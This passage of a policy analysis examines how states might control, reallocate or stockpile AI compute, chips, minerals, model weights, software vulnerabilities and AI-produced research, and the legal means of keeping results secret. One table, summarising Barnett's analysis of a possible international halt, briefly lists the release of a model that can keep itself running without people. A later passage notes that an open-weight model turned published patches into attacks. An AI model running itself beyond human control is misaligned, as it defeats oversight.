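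A government can also move computing power between domestic users without moving any chips. US officials could do this with a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Frontier companies would probably lose the most, because training needs many closely connected chips and these companies use most of the suitable clusters. A project that wanted 500,000 H100-equivalents would need more than a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If that came from OpenAI, the company would have to limit its customers, raise prices or cut research. The US government has not publicly used the Act in this way. China's plan to dispatch computing work nationally would make such transfers routine.

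A state can also pay for computing power, which is gentler than ordering companies to provide it. Congress gave the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to US researchers, $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year. At March 2026 prices, that would rent about 680 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a year. CNAS estimates that private investment is roughly 23,000 times this budget, so without an order or a far larger budget, the US government has almost no influence over how American chips are used.

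### What better efficiency does to control

A limit on chips restricts an actor's capabilities only temporarily, because the same spending on computing power buys a better model each year. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes an access effect, in which more actors can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which everyone, including the largest spender, gets a better model for the same money.

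Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on each training run, a smaller one $100 million and a university group $1 million, and efficiency improves tenfold every two years. The table shows what each run would have cost at the original efficiency, in millions of dollars.

| | Large company | Smaller company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| After 2 years | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
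| After 4 years | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| After 6 years | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

If a dangerous ability needs a training run that would cost $1 billion at the start, the large company has the ability immediately, the smaller one after two years and the university group after six. But by the time the smaller company has it, the large company can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, and may have discovered another ability that nobody else can afford. Its advantage stays at ten to one over the smaller company and a thousand to one over the university group.

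How much time a government gains by restricting a rival's chips depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. Barnett, whose analysis is discussed below, cites estimates that better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Cutting a rival's compute to a tenth would therefore delay it by about two years at the slowest rate and seven months at the fastest. Cheaper hardware would shorten the delay further.

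The model assumes that spending stays constant, that every actor benefits equally from better methods and that nobody uses anyone else's AI model. Large companies have increased their spending and kept some methods secret, which widens their lead. Distillation, theft and open-weight models narrow it. The lead also loses value when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits exceeded 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a richer developer had little left to gain.

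Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their better models to defend everyone else before a dangerous ability spreads, for example by detecting cyberattacks. This would work only where defence keeps pace with attack, and a better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

### When would it be too late to restrain AI?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines what could leave governments unable to stop frontier AI development even if they agreed that they should. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He wants governments to remain able to set up a system that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and let rival states verify each other's compliance.

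Barnett's reasoning depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find. Running it may take only a few, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, the capacity of a laptop's disk. Once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, no known method can prove to other states that every copy is gone. He defines such models broadly, including any that could help build a more dangerous successor or could be modified to do so.

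He identifies 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how far governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's judgment | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can keep itself running without people |
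| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Some of these problems make others worse. If governments lose track of chips, for instance, better algorithms become a bigger problem because they let the missing chips train stronger models. States can also make chips harder to track by keeping secret reserves in case of a future ban.

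Barnett gives no probabilities or dates, does not estimate how many untracked chips would be too many, and rates reversibility by his own judgment. His point about copying is well founded, since a file carries no record of how many copies of it exist. The danger from lost chips is less certain, because it depends on how well developers can train across scattered sites and on how much compute a dangerous model would need.

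Barnett acknowledges there are no clear points of no return and concludes that governments should act early. That advice would be equally good in any year, so it does not help a government decide when to take an expensive measure. It works better as an argument for cheap measures, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, which would help enforce export controls even if governments never wanted a halt. Restricting research is far more burdensome, but without it, progress in algorithms would eventually defeat any limit based on compute.

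### Do controls build up China's chip industry?

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips, and engineers learn to write software for its products. On this view, selling China a limited number of US chips would keep it dependent on them.

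Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. But Beijing set up the Big Fund to invest in its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, and has turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that access to the H200 would help Chinese AI companies in the short term but did not appear to change China's drive for its own chips. If so, selling chips to China gives up some of the US lead without creating the dependence on US chips that is supposed to justify the sales.

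Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's, by Epoch AI's estimate, and extra demand cannot quickly make up for the advanced lithography machines China cannot buy. China still buys older machines, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Congress may also tighten these equipment controls. The Match Act, in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, would press US allies to restrict more equipment and would require ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

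The controls may have sped up Huawei's growth somewhat, though nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without them. If China learned to make advanced lithography machines, controls on finished chips would become much less effective, and Huawei would already have the customers and software to use the new factories.

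## What could a state stockpile, and would it keep its value?

A country that expects to lose access to American chips can build a reserve by buying as many as possible beforehand, and a country that controls the supply can build one by holding some back. Most of the things a state might store for AI lose value much faster than the oil and metals that governments already keep in reserve, which are about as useful after ten years in storage as on the first day.

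| What a state could hold | How fast it loses value | How visible the stock is | Whether rivals can get it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | About a third a year for stored chips, unless there is a shortage | Sales and trade data reveal large purchases, but a warehouse is easy to hide | Only from a few factories |
| Critical minerals | Hardly at all | Large purchases move prices | Yes, from other deposits, though slowly |
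| Power capacity | Slowly, though new chips outgrow old buildings | Very visible | Yes |
| Model weights | The lead over open-weight models lasts about four months | Almost invisible | Yes, by training, distillation or theft |
| Undisclosed software vulnerabilities | All at once, when somebody repairs the flaw | Invisible | Yes, by examining the same software |
| Research results | Slowly, but repeating the work soon becomes much cheaper | Invisible until somebody uses them | Yes, with a good enough model |

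### The cost of keeping chips in a warehouse

AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. If new chips keep improving at that rate, a chip stored unused for a year would be worth about 67% of what it cost (1 ÷ 1.49), and about 30% after three years.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. A government buys a chip and stores it for a year. Its money costs 5% a year after inflation, and there is a 10% chance that a cut-off will make new chips unobtainable by the end of the year. If no cut-off comes, the government could have waited and bought the same performance for 67% of the price. Buying early therefore pays only if the chip would be valuable enough during a cut-off to make up for that loss. The break-even value, as a multiple of the purchase price, is

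V = (1 + r − (1 − p) ÷ (1 + g)) ÷ p

where r is the cost of capital, p the chance of a cut-off and g the yearly improvement in new chips. With these numbers V is about 4.5. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for the improvement runs from 36% to 66% a year, which gives break-even values from 3.9 to 5.1.

The result depends heavily on how likely the cut-off is. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for something that keeps its price, such as a metal.

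| Chance of a cut-off within a year | Break-even value of a chip | Break-even value of a good that keeps its price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2 times its price | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 4.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

A permanent reserve also needs constant renewal. A government that stored $10 billion worth of chips would lose about $3.3 billion in value each year, as much as the United States spent on all non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Even if it replaced that value every year, the reserve would shrink relative to the industry, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

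The calculation leaves out timing and the size of the stockpile. Timing matters because chips improve in jumps. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100. A government that bought H100s in mid-2023 would have lost little in the first year but a great deal in the second. The value of a chip in a cut-off also depends on how many the government already has. The first few thousand might keep tax offices, hospitals and air defence running, and could easily be worth ten times their price. The millionth would be worth far less, so a small reserve can make sense even when a large one does not.

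### Did old chips lose value in 2026?

The calculation assumes that older chips lose value when better ones come out. In 2026 that mostly didn't happen. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

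GPU rents were still rising in the autumn. Two news outlets differ on the figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise in H100 rents since January at 35%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%. Both say that even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029.

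An old chip loses value only if customers can buy a new one instead. When factories cannot meet demand, customers bid for whatever chips are available. Older data centres also help old chips keep their value, because many can supply only about 20 kilowatts to a rack, while a rack of Blackwell chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The owner of an old hall can either keep renting out its A100s or rebuild the hall, which takes time and money.

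If a stored chip keeps its full price, the break-even value at a 10% risk falls from 4.5 to 1.5. If resale prices had risen as fast as rents, storing chips would have paid even without a cut-off. But resale prices also depend on how many years of use a chip has left, and most of this evidence comes from firms that gain when people believe old chips hold their value. CoreWeave rents them out, Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals. The investor Michael Burry took the opposite view in November 2025, accusing the large cloud companies of understating depreciation by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. He has been wrong about 2026, but his forecast runs to 2028, and the chip shortage may end by then.

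A government could not count on another shortage like this one. If it bought chips during a shortage, it would take them from companies that were already turning customers away, and the price would not include the value of the work those companies could no longer do.

### Chinese purchases ahead of US controls

Buying early is clearly worthwhile when buyers expect export restrictions, as China's stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory shows. The United States restricted exports of this stacked memory, which AI chips need, on 2 December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Chinese companies had anticipated the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules* relayed a Reuters report that Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were buying the memory from Samsung. Asia Times reported that China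 accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of 2024.

In the month before the restrictions took effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million Samsung memory chips, probably worth more than $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. By then a cut-off was almost certain. If the chance of a cut-off is 90%, a chip bought in advance breaks even if it is worth only about 1.1 times its price after the cut-off. Much of the memory was one or two generations old, but this hardly mattered because the companies could not expect to buy anything newer.

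Huawei's stock of memory let it keep making AI processors, but later limited how many it could make. According to Wccftech, Huawei could have produced 805,000 Ascend 910C processors but did not have enough memory for them. A stockpile of one component can therefore be used only as far as the supply of the others allows.

Purchases of complete chips followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, rose from $1.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.43 billion a year later. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025, and by the third quarter spending had fallen to $0.21 billion. Chinese companies were also using more AI, so some of the increase was ordinary demand, and it is unclear from these figures how much was stockpiling.

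The H20's price gives a rough idea of what chips are worth during a partial cut-off. The H20 delivered about a third of an H100's peak performance per dollar, so Chinese buyers were paying about three times as much for the same peak speed. That probably overstates the premium, because the H20 has plenty of memory and runs trained models better than its peak speed suggests. In September 2026, a single offer priced an H100 server in China at 3.4 million yuan, or about $63,000 for each of its eight chips. That is 2.4 times the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives as the 2025 price of the chip alone, though the server's other parts account for some of the difference. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* warns that this one offer is too little to judge the market by.

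The premium seems even smaller for rents. SMM's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) lists a one-year lease on an H100 server in north-western China at 87,000 yuan a month in October, or about $2.20 per chip per hour. That is slightly less than the American contract price in March. Smuggling and computing rented abroad presumably keep Chinese prices down, so a complete cut-off would raise them further. But none of these figures reaches the 4.5 times that would justify storing chips against a 10% risk.

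### Chips already in use as a reserve

A government can have chips in an emergency without storing them if it has the legal power to reprioritise computing work, through the kind of priority order described earlier. It can then leave companies to buy and replace the chips, and use those chips when it needs to. An H100 rented out constantly at $2.35 an hour earns more than $20,000 a year before the costs of power, building and staff. In storage it earns nothing, and newer models reduce its value just as much.

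Under the US Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, airlines promise planes to the military in an emergency and in return can compete for its peacetime transport business. The military used these planes in the Gulf War and in the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. An equivalent scheme for computing could work faster, since operators can load a different model onto a cluster without moving equipment. It would also be cheaper than stockpiling hardware in a warehouse, because the government would pay only for guaranteed access in an emergency.

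Such a reserve can include only chips that the government is able to requisition. The United States already has a very large one, because most of the world's AI computing power is located there. A country that rents its computing power from data centres abroad has almost nothing to requisition. Requisitioning chips also interrupts other customers' work, so a government would need to know in advance which work could stop.

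Public computing pools are a small version of the same idea. They exist to give researchers and young companies affordable access, but the state that pays for them could give other work priority in a crisis. In March 2020 the US government and several technology companies opened supercomputers to COVID-19 research in this way. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculates that the main US pool for AI, the National AI Research Resource, offers the equivalent of only about 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 350 times as much at the end of 2025.

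California's planned pool, CalCompute, is even less developed. The state law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 set up a commission to study the project but provided no money for chips. New York's Empire AI consortium already serves the state's leading universities. Europe's public supercomputers are larger, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, and are free for approved researchers. Companies may use them if they publish their results. Nagar and Eaves consider the American programmes too small even for university research, so the programmes would add little to a national reserve.

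Power capacity may be a better reserve than chips. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, so stored chips are of little use in an emergency unless there is already a powered site to run them. In August 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts running. A government could secure sites, grid connections and generators in advance, and these would be useful whichever chip came next. They would still lose some value, as the old 20-kilowatt halls did, and leaving grid connections idle would frustrate others waiting for one. Rivals could also see the construction by satellite.

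### Project Vault

The largest new American reserve is Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of minerals. President Trump announced it in February 2026 and said, "We don't want to ever go through what we went through a year ago," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Unveils $12 Billion Mineral Reserve With Record Ex-Im Loan* (2026). He was referring to Chinese export restrictions that had forced some US manufacturers to cut production. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Mondaq's *Breaking China's Stranglehold*.

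Most of Project Vault's money is a 15-year loan of up to $10 billion from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a federal agency that normally finances US exports. Private investors were to add about $1.67 billion. The traders Glencore and Mercuria have since committed $1 billion to finding and storing minerals, according to Baskaran's *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (2026). Mercuria's share is $500 million, according to Mishra's *Mercuria pledges $500m to Project Vault minerals initiative* (2026).

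Project Vault buys minerals on behalf of particular companies and sells them back only to those companies, as Atlantic Council's *Key questions on how Project Vault can secure minerals supplies* explains. The country's petroleum reserve, by contrast, holds oil that belongs to the federal government and that the president can order onto the open market. Investing News Network's *Trump Unveils Plan for US$12 Billion Critical Minerals Stockpile* reports that each manufacturer in Project Vault commits in advance to buy a set quantity at a set price, and pays fees that cover the interest and storage. It may take minerals out in normal times if it replaces them, and has full access in a major disruption. Participants include General Motors, Boeing and Google.

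This makes users pay for their own insurance, so they have a reason not to ask for more than they need. But companies outside the scheme get no protection from it. Defence firms warned in October that the stockpile could start a contest for scarce materials and raise prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because Project Vault's funding is about ten times the value of the materials in the existing National Defense Stockpile, and some of these minerals trade in tiny markets. In 2025 the government withdrew an offer to buy $500 million of cobalt because it could not find enough acceptable supply.

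Minerals such as gallium suit a reserve much better than chips because they don't become outdated, while improved chips come out every year. But a mineral reserve protects against a shortage of raw materials, and would not supply the United States with finished AI chips if it lost access to TSMC's factories.

### The attempt to corner uranium

A state can also buy a mineral to keep it from everyone else. In June 1944 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy, from outside their own territories. The United States and Britain shared the cost. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, chaired the Trust. He had already sent geologists to survey deposits around the world.

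The most important deposit was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was far richer than almost any other. In September 1944 the Belgian government in exile gave the United States and Britain first claim on the Congo's uranium. In April 1945 American troops removed about 1,100 tonnes of ore from a German salt works before Soviet forces could occupy the area. By the end of 1945 Groves estimated that the Trust controlled about 97% of the world's uranium production. He thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore.

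The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In 1945, its search teams had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Yuli Khariton, one of the searchers, said this saved the project about a year. The Soviet Union then mined uranium in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, often using prisoners or forced labourers. Much of the ore was poor, but the government was willing to spend almost any amount to get it.

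Groves's 97% was the wrong measure because it referred to existing mines, and uranium is a fairly common element that few people had looked for before 1940. The Trust succeeded as a reserve, since it supplied the American and British programmes with ore. Its effort to deny uranium to a determined rival gained at most a few years, and possibly less, because Soviet spies were shortening the work at the same time.

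Advanced chips would be harder to replace in this way. The Soviet Union could mine uranium in its own territory, but China would need lithography machines, which have to be built. Still, a state's share of present production does not show how long a rival will need to replace that supply. The Trust's share looked overwhelming until a rival with enough money and no concern for cost began looking elsewhere.

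### Storing results and models instead of hardware

A state that already has chips and useful work for them is better off running models now and saving the results than putting the chips aside, because a chip that does a year's work still exists at the end of the year. A correct proof or vaccine design stays correct, and a repaired program stays repaired. Results also take up almost no space, and a later embargo cannot remove them.

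Buying extra computing time purely to stockpile results is harder to justify. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests falls five- to tenfold a year. If that held for research, work costing $10 million today would cost $1–2 million next year. On the same assumptions as before, including a 10% chance of a cut-off, a result with no use before the cut-off would have to be worth 9 or 10 times its cost, twice the figure for a stored chip. Real research may not become cheaper that quickly, because test scores are an imperfect guide to it and the hardest problems need the newest and most expensive models.

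The best results to produce early are those that are immediately useful or slow to put into practice. A drug has to go through trials and a new battery material needs a factory, so starting a year earlier can bring the benefit a year earlier, which may justify expensive computing. A state would still need some chips during a crisis, because it cannot analyse an enemy's messages before they are sent. Keeping valuable results from rivals would also be difficult.

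Model weights are cheap to store, but a secret stockpile of them would quickly lose its value. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a government kept a frontier model secret to preserve its lead, freely downloadable models would soon match it.

Stored models make more sense as insurance, because an old model does not become worse at its old tasks. When the US order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5, a foreign government with its own chips and a downloaded open-weight model could have carried on with that model, though it would have been a few months behind. The file costs almost nothing to keep, so most of the expense is the hardware to run it.

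### Whether to keep or disclose a software flaw

Governments have stockpiled software vulnerabilities for decades, meaning flaws that let an outsider break into a system. A flaw is most useful to an intelligence agency while the software's maker does not know about it. But the same flaw usually exists in computers in the agency's own country, so keeping it secret leaves the agency's own citizens exposed.

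The United States decides between these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies. A board from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments then considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether the maker can repair it. It weighs these against the flaw's value for spying or military operations and whether the agency has another way in. If the board cannot agree, it votes, and each year it reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret. Some flaws never go through the process, for example because of agreements with foreign partners.

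The danger of stockpiling software flaws became obvious in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools and published them. Criminals and states soon used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals even though Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier.

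The argument for keeping flaws depends on other people not finding them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 of these vulnerabilities and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose only about 6% of a typical stock within a year. At that rate an agency could expect most of its stock to last. AI that finds many flaws undermines that expectation, because everyone with a similar model can search the same software. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models 6–7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber work, so a flaw that only the strongest model can find today may be findable by any competent group within months.

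This should move the balance towards disclosure, especially for software that a country's own people use widely. The UK AI Security Institute's report on trends in frontier AI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use it to find and repair flaws. An agency may also lose less by disclosing a flaw if models can quickly find a replacement.

A board that considers each flaw separately could not handle thousands, however, so it would need general rules, such as disclosing every flaw in common software unless an agency makes a specific case for keeping it secret. Software makers also need people to check and distribute repairs. Publishing a repair can itself reveal the flaw, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which an open-weight model turned published repairs into working attacks before users had received the update.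 Disclosure therefore protects people only if makers can deliver repairs quickly.

Some flaws would still be worth keeping, such as those in military systems that only a rival uses. But the rival can run its own models on those systems and will usually have better access to the code.

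## Could a state keep scientific results produced by AI to itself?

A state could probably keep some AI-produced results secret for years, but mainly those that depend on data, equipment or tests its rivals lack. It would struggle to keep a mathematical proof secret for more than a few months, because a rival with a similar model can ask the same question. The US government's legal powers to keep results secret depend on the subject of the research, who paid for it and whether anyone has applied for a patent, rather than on how easily a rival could reproduce the result.

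### What US law lets the government hide

The broadest power covers nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called "restricted data", which Congress kept when it rewrote the Act in 1954. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category includes all information about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it.

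No court has finally decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb using only unclassified sources. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Officials apply a milder rule to some methods of enriching uranium, letting researchers work openly on a new method until it shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities.

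The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any subject, but it applies only to patent applications. The patent office screens every application and shows sensitive ones to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and issue a secrecy order. Some orders only restrict exports, while others prohibit all disclosure. They can apply even to an invention that a private person made without government money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation but must prove a loss, which is hard if the order stops them showing the invention to customers or investors, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

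At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The patent office had issued 356 of them that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Two less authoritative sources, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* and *Your patent sucks*, put the total for 2025 at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors. The first also reports 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn, which exactly matches the increase from the 2024 total.

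NSDD-189, a presidential directive from 1985, says that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any it needs to control. Fundamental research means basic and applied work that scientists would ordinarily publish, as opposed to work that a company would keep to itself. The directive is not a statute, so a president could withdraw it.

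### When a company's model does the research

The restricted data rule would apply to a model much as it does to a person. If a model worked out a new detail of warhead design for a customer, the AI company's servers would hold information that few of its employees had clearance to see, and the company might not recognise that the information was restricted.

Officials can classify other research only if the government owns, produces or controls it. They could therefore classify results they commissioned from OpenAI, but not results OpenAI produced for itself.

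A company could easily avoid a secrecy order by publishing a discovery or keeping it as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. Nobody can patent a mathematical proof as such. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor, so a company has little reason to seek a patent on something its model invented alone.

NSDD-189 would give an AI company little protection, since it covers federally funded work and excludes proprietary research. US export rules generally exempt published research, so the government has the most power between a discovery and its publication, when it could issue an export order like the one on Fable 5. However, a purely mathematical proof might not count as controlled technology, and a company that wanted to publish could argue that the First Amendment protects its right to do so. Officials would also have to learn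 of the result before publication, and the reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning covers only hacks and safeguard failures.

### The physicists who stopped publishing

Scientists have sometimes kept research secret without any law requiring it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. Within weeks, the physicist Leo Szilard was urging colleagues not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in spring 1939 it published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. German physicists soon alerted their government.

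In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and authors agreed to delay the sensitive ones. Such secrecy probably did some good. Enrico Fermi had already withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a worse result that Fermi's figures might have corrected, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

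But the lack of publications was itself a clue. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh and noticed that the leading American researchers on fission had stopped publishing about it. He concluded that they were working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The programme resumed later that year, but it is hard to say how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

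### The NSA and academic cryptography

The US government had less success keeping research in cryptography, the study of codes, secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The following year J. A. Meyer, whom journalists identified as an employee of the National Security Agency, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers that publishing such work could break arms export rules.

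In 1978 the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained secrecy orders on a university researcher's cipher device and on the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones. The inventors went to the press, and the orders lasted only months. That year, Justice Department lawyers advised that requiring private researchers to get government permission before publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then arranged for researchers to voluntarily submit papers for review. That system lasted about ten years and broke down as businesses began to use cryptography. The agency kept some influence by funding research and shaping national standards.

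British intelligence discovered the central methods of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Academics rediscovered them within a few years, so the secrecy kept the idea from others only briefly, and it deprived Britain of the credit and the chance to develop the technology commercially.

A voluntary scheme might be easier to arrange with AI companies than with the academics of the 1970s, who were more numerous and had less to lose by refusing. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, and the government is both their customer and their regulator. But an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers or anyone running an open-weight model.

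### The Genesis Mission

The government has more control over results when it helps to produce them. On 24 November 2025, President Trump told the Energy Department to build a shared platform for AI research that combines government supercomputers, AI models and federal scientific data (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). His order describes the data as the largest such collection in the world and compares the project to the Manhattan Project.

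The platform must comply with classification rules, and outside users must pass strict vetting. The order does not specify which results should be secret, and LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that it refers to no particular regulations. The order also leaves the department to write the policies on who owns inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs. Research teams typically keep ownership while the government gets the right to use the invention, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That right does not by itself let the government stop the owner from publishing. The order lists publications among the outcomes that the department must report each year.

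Classified work in the Genesis Mission takes place separately under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US warheads, according to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the mission expanded in July 2026 to 20 federal agencies and 33 scientific challenges, one of which is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components.

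The department showed the platform that month in a pre-recorded video and announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. By November there were 297 projects, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee instead proposed capping funding for Genesis work at about $468 million, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Officials have mostly announced partners, awards and money, so it is too early to judge the science.

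Secrets will be hard to keep in a network of this size. The Manhattan Project told most of its workers only what they needed for their own jobs, and Soviet spies still obtained its bomb designs. The Energy Department takes the danger seriously. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* describes how its teams use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses, which protects against hackers better than against a researcher who chooses to reveal secrets.

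### How long would it take to screen 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

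OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

A government that wanted to catch dangerous results before publication would need to know what someone could do with each one, and checking the proof in Lean would not reveal this. Some subjects are obviously sensitive, such as lattice cryptography, which underlies new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, produced results in that field, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). But uses can also be hard to foresee, and few people expected the study of prime numbers to matter to spies until cryptographers used it in the 1970s.

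The table gives a rough estimate of the work, assuming that one specialist looks at every manuscript and that some need close study. The hours are guesses, but a recent case gives some guide to them. This summer OpenAI published ten results in a paper of nearly 250 pages. Scientific American reported that experts studied it for days before complaining that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit.

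| | Light screening | Medium | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at each manuscript | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Share that needs close study | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Close study of each of those | 20 hours | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| Total | About 1,400 hours | About 7,200 hours | About 31,800 hours |
| Full-time years of work, at 1,800 hours each | 0.8 | 4 | 18 |

In the medium case, each manuscript takes ten hours of expert time, while the average result takes three hours of computing. To finish within a month, the government would need about 48 mathematicians with security clearance, covering fields from number theory to statistical physics. OpenAI can run many copies of its model at once, but the government could not quickly find another 48 such people for the next release.

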